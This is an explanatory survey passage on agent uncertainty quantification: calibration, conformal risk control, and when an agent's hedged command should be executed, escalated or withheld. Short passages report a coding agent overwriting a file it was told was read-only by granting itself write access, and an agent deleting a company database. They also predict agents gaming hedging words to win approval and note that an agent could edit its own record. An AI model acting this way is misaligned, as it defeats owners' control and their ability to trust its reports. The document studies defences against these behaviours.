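Ordinary agents keep a record of what they did and saw, but not of how sure they were. An agent may therefore write at step 3 that a folder name is "probably" right, then treat the name as a fact by step 10. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this without any training. At each step the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts in words, and both stay in its memory for later steps.

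If the stated confidence falls below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent doesn't act yet. It generates three new proposals, with an instruction to address the doubts it has just described. Each possible action *a* then gets a score that rewards both confidence and agreement:

*S*(*a*) = (sum of the confidences of the proposals that chose *a*) / 3

Suppose two proposals say to archive a folder, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and one says to delete it, with 0.95. Archiving scores 0.57 and deleting 0.32, so archiving wins even though the proposal to delete had the highest confidence. If the winning score is below the threshold, an agent that was working from only its recent steps loads its full history and tries again.

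The table shows the share of tasks completed in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Doubts kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Several samples, most consistent one chosen | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflection below the threshold | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the gain came from reflection, and memory alone added only about 2 points. Plain sampling, which ignores the agent's doubts, produced over half of the total gain on both tasks, so some of the benefit probably comes from the extra computation. The full method still did better than sampling, and it reduced the expected calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.31 to 0.17 on ALFWorld and from 0.34 to 0.19 on WebShop.

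Reflection can also raise an agent's confidence in a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones. Successful runs usually started with high confidence and had less room to rise, but the confidence after reflection would still mislead a program that used nothing else. The method fixed 14.3% of cases and broke 3.6%. These seem to be percentages of all ALFWorld tasks, because their difference matches the overall gain of 10.7 points.

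A later study, Matsnev's *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), found less encouraging results from adding such instructions to a prompt. It tested five models on five sets of tasks with three prompts. The first had the agent give a confidence and an explanation at each step but didn't keep them in memory. The second kept them, as in the January method. The third also had the agent assess how completely the user had specified the request, and ask for clarification if too much was missing.

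Average success fell from 28.6% with the first prompt to 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with the third. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution". Where the agent succeeded with the first prompt but failed with the third, it often focused its reasoning on whether the request was clear and then gave little thought to the action. The third prompt did make agents better at recognising requests with missing details, as intended.

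The 0.8-point decline could easily be chance, though, because each average comes from at most 2,500 runs per prompt and has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The effect also differed widely between models. Keeping doubts in memory raised GPT-5.1's success from 32% to 42% on WebShop and from 58% to 69% on ALFWorld, while DeepSeek V3.2's success on WebShop fell from 23% to 8%.

The two studies don't contradict each other much. Matsnev didn't test reflection, which produced most of the gains in the January study. Even Matsnev's simplest prompt asked for a confidence rating, whereas the January baseline was an ordinary agent. Neither study shows that a developer can add a request for doubts to any agent and expect the agent to work better.

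The later study is stronger evidence against reading the confidence as a probability. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every prompt on every set of tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. The tasks explain some of the difference from the January results, since GPT-5.1 completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks in the shopping set where half of the requests were incomplete. On the original WebShop tasks, keeping doubts in memory gave an ECE of 0.26, fairly close to the 0.19 that Zhang and colleagues measured for the same technique.

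### Confidence or just length?

A score for a whole run can predict failure without reflecting the agent's doubts. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at every step of every run. The product of those confidences is 60% after 10 steps and 13% after 40. If failing runs are longer, as they often are, the product will separate failures from successes even though the agent stated the same confidence in both.

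Matsnev tested this by replacing GPT-5.1's confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping the same number of steps. Another substitute was 1 divided by the number of steps. The table shows the AUROC for predicting success, with each range covering the three prompts.

| Score | ALFWorld | WebShop | REAL (simulated websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
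| Product of random numbers | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

On ALFWorld, an AUROC above 0.9 looks like excellent self-knowledge, but counting the steps worked better with every prompt. On WebShop, the real confidences added a little beyond length. (The paper's formula takes a root that should remove most of the length effect. The published scores fit a plain product instead, because the random scores were evidently close to zero.)

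The final number of steps is known only after a run ends, too late to stop it. For a fairer comparison, the survey used a simple model based only on the number of steps taken so far. On ALFWorld, this model had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the agents' own forecasts scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing, so a program that relied on them would have stopped the wrong runs. On HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps, the step count gave almost no information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step count did.

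Correcting Llama's forecasts reduced their ECE to less than 0.001 and brought their AUROC to 0.50, because the corrected forecasts gave almost every run the same low chance of success.

### Scoring the whole run

How a program combines confidence values from different steps can matter more than which confidence signal it uses. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on four sets of tasks in which agents call tools over several turns, such as changing a customer's airline booking. For Qwen3.5 9B on telecom support, the probability of the tokens in each action had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the run, but 0.23 when only the first turn's value was used. No method of combining turns worked well for every model and task.

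A program can also learn the combination from past runs. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of each run, mostly from its token probabilities. The features include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and how many steps there were. A logistic regression then turned them into a probability of success. The table compares the better version of this regression with stated confidence.

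| Questions | ECE: stated | ECE: learned | AUROC: stated | AUROC: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the hardest questions, calibration went from very poor to very good, but the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed. GPT's rescaled estimates on the coding tasks had the same weakness. The learned score was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the two easier sets, but it requires token probabilities and past runs with known outcomes.

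A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the model to judge the completed run, or have the agent repeat the task and check whether it takes the same actions. Bouchard and Chauhan found that both methods usually worked better than token probabilities. The average AUROC was 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for the model's judgment and 0.71 for agreement between the actions in repeated runs. These averages use the best version of each method for each model and task, so they overstate how well all three work.

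Repeating the task required three more complete runs. That is reasonable for a booking in a simulator, but the server's owner can't test an agent's consistency by letting it delete the same folder four times. The extra runs would have to happen in a copy of the server before the agent acts on the real one.

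## What rule outside the model can turn a hedge into a safe action?

The agent can send a proposed command, such as a deletion, and a short report to an ordinary program, and only that program has permission to run the command. To decide whether to run it, the program uses the report's hedging word, the kind of command, how much harm a mistake would do, and how often past proposals with the same word were right. RiskEval tested a simple version of this on exam questions, where a threshold rule in software usually did better than the model's own decisions.

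The agent must not be able to change those permissions, because no rule about hedges can restrain an agent that can give itself write access. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail their users, includes a scenario in which a user told a coding agent that a directory was read-only. The agent agreed to propose a change instead of making it, but then gave itself write access to a file in the directory and overwrote it.

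### Acting on only some proposals

Selective prediction means accepting some of a model's answers and holding back the rest. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* restates the standard rule, which comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. If the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and *λ* for holding back, the program should accept an answer when its probability of being right is at least 1 − *λ*. If the penalty for holding back is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 95%.

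Coverage is the share of proposals the program accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted proposals that are wrong. The sorting signal introduced earlier gives 90% confidence to half of the answers and 30% to the rest. With that signal, a program that accepts everything has 100% coverage and 40% selective risk. Accepting only answers with at least 50% confidence lowers coverage to 50% and selective risk to 10%. Neither number means much alone, because a program can avoid all errors by accepting nothing.

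Allahyar and colleagues distinguish this threshold rule from a model's own answer of "I don't know". Training determines when the model gives that answer, while the program applies its threshold afterwards. An application can use both by accepting "I don't know" and withholding any other answer that falls below the threshold.

### Asking a person

So far the choice has been between deleting the folder and leaving it alone. Suppose the program can also ask somebody who knows whether the folder is needed, at a cost of *k*. If the folder is unused, that person approves the deletion and the gain is *G* − *k*. If it is needed, they refuse and the only loss is *k*. The expected values are:

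- delete: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- ask: *pG* − *k*
- leave: 0

Deleting is at least as good as asking when (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *k*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *k*/*L*. Asking is at least as good as leaving the files when *p* ≥ *k*/*G*. With *G* = 1, *L* = 19 and *k* = 0.1, the program should delete the files when *p* is above about 0.995, ask when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.995, and leave the files when *p* is lower. In the earlier example, these values correspond to a gain of $10, a loss of $190 and a question that costs $1 of somebody's time.

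| Chance that deleting is right | Delete | Ask | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$180.00 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| 80% | −$30.00 | $7.00 | $0 |
| 95% | $0.00 | $8.50 | $0 |
| 99% | $8.00 | $8.90 | $0 |
| 99.9% | $9.80 | $8.99 | $0 |

Letting the program ask a cheap question raises the threshold for deleting from 95% to 99.5%, but it also makes "probably" useful. At 80%, the program now asks instead of leaving the folder alone and gaining nothing. It stops asking altogether only when a question costs $9.50 or more, and the threshold for deleting is then 95% again.

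All this assumes the person answers correctly. In research on learning to defer, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reviews, a system defers only when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Suppose the owner approves every good deletion but also half of the bad ones. Asking is then the best option only when the probability that the deletion is good is between about 91% and 99%. Below that range, the program should leave the files.

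A question also has to be able to change the outcome. The same survey points out that two runs can have the same risk of failure even though a quick question would prevent one failure and nothing would prevent the other. The person also has to know the answer. Someone who wants more disk space knows how much they need, but may not know which programs open a folder.

The user can usually clear up doubts about the request itself. Matsnev's third prompt had the agent rate these doubts separately, and the program asked the user for clarification when the rating reached a fixed level. On household tasks where half of the requests lacked details, this raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless questions, by 73% over a prompt with a single confidence rating.

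### Confidence that is right where it matters

Under the three-action rule, many errors in confidence don't change what the program does. It asks about a folder at both 60% and 80% confidence, so confusing those two levels does no harm. An error matters when it moves the confidence across the 10% or 99.5% threshold.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this idea into a definition. A forecast is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if the average loss that it implies equals the average loss that actually occurs, for each of those loss functions and each decision rule that suits one of them:

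E[ℓ(*Ŷ*, *δ*)] = E[ℓ(*Y*, *δ*)]

Here *δ* is the action chosen from the forecast, *Y* is the real outcome, *Ŷ* is an outcome drawn from the forecast probabilities, and ℓ is the loss. In return, a user whose losses are in the set knows the average loss in advance and can't do better with a rule designed for other losses in the set.

For one fixed set of costs in the deletion example, the program can predict its average gain correctly if average confidence equals the share of unused folders within each group that gets the same action. Suppose an agent gives 60% confidence to 100 folders, of which 80 are unused, and 80% confidence to another 100, of which 60 are unused. The agent is more confident about the group with fewer unused folders, and its expected calibration error is 0.2. But the program asks about all 200 folders, and the average gain predicted from the agent's confidence is $6 per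 folder, the same as the actual average.

This rule therefore needs a word table with only three groups, for words that lead the agent to delete the files, ask a question, or leave the files alone. Models rank "likely" and "I believe" differently from task to task, but this doesn't matter as long as both still lead to a question.

Zhao and colleagues show that ordinary calibration is the special case of decision calibration in which the user either answers or says "I don't know". They also warn that their definition concerns average losses and doesn't guarantee anything about a single decision. If the loss function changes, the developer has to check the groups again. Decision calibration also becomes hard to compute when there are many possible outcomes, as *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows, but a yes-or-no question avoids that problem.

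### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction requires even less of a model's confidence. It turns any score into a list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was an early application to language models that plan a robot's actions.

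In one of their examples, somebody tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The program reads the model's token probability for each option.
3. The researchers collect past situations with known right answers. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
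4. They sort the scores. With 99 situations and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest.
5. In a new situation, the program keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus that score. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the program keeps options with a probability of at least 30%. The plastic bowl, at 55%, and the metal one, at 35%, both remain, so the robot asks.

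If the new situation resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model leaves more options on the list. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain option letters, the robot's planner needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%, but it still met its target.

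A robot may have to ask for help often to meet the guarantee. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, the target success rate was 75%. The robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of the trials. The guarantee also assumes that the person helps faithfully and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

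### Limiting harm

With a list of options, every mistake counts the same. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method's guarantee to the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. If the loss can rise, the guarantee can fail completely.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied this to agents that operate a phone. A separately trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke, and a program executes those whose risk is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers label *n* past proposals as harmful or harmless and choose a budget *α*. They then take the highest threshold for which:

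(harmful past actions below the threshold + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 999 past proposals and a budget of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine harmful actions, because the next action could be harmful too. For the same reason, the budget can't be below 1/(*n* + 1), so 99 proposals can't support a budget under 1%.

A second model examines each blocked action and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. On 150 phone tasks designed to invite harm, this system got the right result on 80%, versus 44% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the safeguard. But its harm rate was slightly higher, at 4.4% versus 3.6%. It intervened needlessly 19% of the time on those tasks and 0.4% on harmless ones.

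Feng and colleagues write that a budget of 1% means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because it counts harmful executed actions as a share of all proposals. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and the program executes 100, of which ten are harmful. Those ten are 1% of the proposals but 10% of the executed actions. An owner deciding whether to let the agent delete files without asking first needs the 10% figure.

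*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method for controlling the error rate among accepted answers. The program starts with the strictest threshold and calculates an upper limit on the error rate among the answers it would accept. It then loosens the threshold step by step, recalculating the limit each time, and stops before the limit exceeds the target. Conformal risk control doesn't fit here because this error rate can rise or fall as the threshold changes.

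### What the guarantee covers

Conformal guarantees hold on average over cases like those in the calibration data, not for each folder or each hedging word. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of cases. A method that is always right about the large group and always wrong about the small one meets a 90% target. On a server, the large group could be log files and the small one financial records.

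The average is also taken over the different sets of past cases the developer could have collected, so the true rate for any one set may be above or below the target. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the true rate will typically be between 88% and 92%.

Calibrating each group separately solves the problem of the small group if the program can recognise the groups and has enough cases from each. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read text containing hidden malicious instructions, such as one to change a payment's recipient. If the only limit is an average error rate of *α* across all fields in the agents' commands, a type of field that makes up a share *s* of them can have an error rate as high as *α*/*s*. Recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of fields, so a 1% average limit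 allowed an error rate of about 8% for them. By the same formula, if deletions are 2% of an agent's commands, a 1% limit over all commands allows half of the deletions to be wrong.

The rarest fields were the hardest to protect. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in each calibration set, far too few to support a 1% limit, so Rahman and colleagues had to pool them with other risky fields.

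A 1% failure limit on each step of a 20-step task allows up to 20% of tasks to fail. Ren and colleagues avoided this by scoring each whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also uses complete runs to calibrate a robot's threshold for requesting help, so the limit applies to failed tasks rather than single actions.

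### How many clean cases does a word need?

Suppose an agent has called *n* folders "almost certainly unused", and somebody has checked them all and found no errors. If the true error rate were *r*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To support an error rate below *r* at 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%. The table gives the number of independent cases required when there are no errors and when there is one.

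| Error rate to rule out | Cases with no errors | Cases with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.53% (1 in 190) | 568 | 900 |

The last row applies when the program could ask a question for $1 instead of risking a $190 loss. Few hedging words will ever have the 568 checked cases it requires on one kind of task. Fifty-nine cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 5%, which would mean an expected loss of over $9 per deletion, compared with $1 for asking.

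The cases also have to be independent. If an agent concluded from one configuration file that 59 folders were unused, those conclusions are closer to one case than to 59. A deletion that nobody complained about may be a mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

Developers can also be misled if they choose which word to trust after looking at the results. Suppose an agent uses 20 words, each with a true error rate of 5% and 59 checked cases. There is about a 63% chance that at least one word will have no errors in its checked cases, purely by luck. Requiring 117 error-free cases per word would keep the chance of any word passing by luck at 5% or below.

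The program can collect these cases while it asks questions, since each answer shows whether the proposal was right. It can keep asking for a while, because acting alone saves at most the $1 cost of each question. If "almost certainly" is right 99.8% of the time, acting alone saves 62 cents per folder. If it is right only 98% of the time, acting alone costs $2.80 more per folder than asking.

### When a word supports only a range

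A record usually supports a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose "almost certainly" could mean anything from 97% to 99.9%. Compared with asking, deleting would lose $4.70 per folder at 97% and gain $0.81 at 99.9%. Without a reason to favour the high end, the program should ask.

At the other end of the scale, suppose "possibly unused" covers 5% to 60%. Asking would lose $0.50 at worst and gain $5 at best. A program that considered only the worst case would leave the files, but that seems too cautious when the possible loss is so small. A reasonable rule is therefore:

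- delete only if the lowest probability in the range is above the threshold for deleting;
- leave the files only if the highest probability is below the threshold for asking;
- otherwise ask.

Under this rule, no word on the official scales is strong enough for the program to delete something without asking first, because even the IPCC's "virtually certain" starts at 99%. When the program has a range from the agent's own record, it should use that instead.

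### When the record stops applying

A count of clean cases, like a fitted word table, may mean very little once the agent's work changes or its developer installs a new model. Rahman and colleagues call their limits certified only when new cases resemble the calibration data or after recalibration. Otherwise, they simply report their test results.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe two partial remedies. If the mix of cases has changed in a known way, the developer can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This works only if similar cases still have similar outcomes. If conditions drift slowly, the developer can give more weight to recent cases, but this reduces the amount of evidence. When each case counts 1% less than the one after it, even an endless record provides only as much evidence as about 199 equally weighted cases, fewer than the 299 clean cases needed for a 1%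 limit. A new model version should start with no record, and people should answer its questions until it has one.

Some harmful actions are too rare for any record to help. An agent may have to delete a company's only customer database just once, so there will never be 299 comparable cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes capability gating, in which the program withholds whole classes of irreversible commands instead of judging each proposal, so the agent can't run them even when it is wrongly certain.

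Asking too many questions can also make the rule fail. *Babysitting AI Agents* lists asking too little and asking too much as failures. Each request takes time, and an owner who receives 50 a day may start approving them unread. If the owner approved good and bad deletions equally often, as people nearly did with the AI's original messages in the puzzle game, asking at a cost of $1 would never be the best of the three options, whatever the agent's confidence. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) finds that outside intervention does harm when it interrupts work that was going well. But it also finds that a model's stated confidence is too unreliable for the model to use in discarding its own bad reasoning, so the developer can't just leave that job to the agent.

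### Words that win approval

Suppose a program runs a command when the agent says "almost certainly" and sends it to a person when the agent says "probably". If the developer then trains the agent to complete more tasks, and the reward doesn't count mistakes that appear later, training will favour whichever wording gets commands through, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anybody. The same thing could happen without training if the agent keeps notes on which reports led to approval, or if a developer chooses the prompt that finishes the most jobs.

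This is a prediction from how rewards work, not an observed result. Suppose an agent has used "almost certainly" for 100 folders, all of them unused, and "probably" for 400, of which 320 were unused. If it now describes both kinds of folder as "almost certainly unused", the phrase is right 84% of the time. Each deletion then loses $22 on average, while the program still relies on the old record, in which the phrase was always right.

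Hiding the word table from the agent won't prevent this, because the agent can learn by trial and error which words work. Random checks are better. If a person examines 20 randomly chosen folders before the program deletes them, there is a 97% chance that at least one will turn out to be needed. The program can also track how often the agent uses each word, and start asking again if "almost certainly" suddenly becomes five times as common.

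The developer can also reduce the incentive by scoring the agent's words against what happened, as in training methods that penalise misplaced confidence. An independent group should keep the record of outcomes, since an agent that can edit its own record could make it look better without becoming more accurate.

### Checks that need no confidence report

Many checks work without knowing how sure the agent is:

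| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run: list the files without deleting them | A wrong path, or far more files than expected | Files that somebody still needs |
| Trial removal: rename the folder for a week | Programs that open it every day | A program that runs once a year |
| Required confirmation | Deletions that the owner knows are wrong | Deletions that the owner approves unread |
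| Moving the files to cheaper storage | Nothing beforehand, but most mistakes become repairable | Harm done before anybody restores them |

Software can also enforce the order of these steps. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a library that gives an agent only the tools allowed at the current stage of a task. The library rejects any other call before it takes effect, and the agent can request but not make decisions reserved for people. On the server, the delete command could stay unavailable until the program has verified a backup and the owner has confirmed, regardless of any hedge in the agent's report. There was no confirmation step like this when the agent deleted PocketOS's database.

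A backup also reduces the need for questions. If restoring a folder costs $2 instead of $190, and a question still costs $1, the threshold for deleting without asking falls from 99.5% to 50%. But the backup has to be on separate storage to free any disk space, and the cost of that storage reduces the gain.

Tests can also be combined with a hedge. Suppose "probably" has been right 80% of the time for this kind of folder, and a trial removal reveals 90% of the folders that are still in use without any false alarms. If nothing breaks, the probability that the folder is unused rises to:

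0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 97.6%

That is still below 99.5%, so the program should ask. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the probability to about 99.8%, which is high enough to delete the folder. But another week of trial removal would not be independent, because the program that prepares the annual accounts would probably not run in either week.
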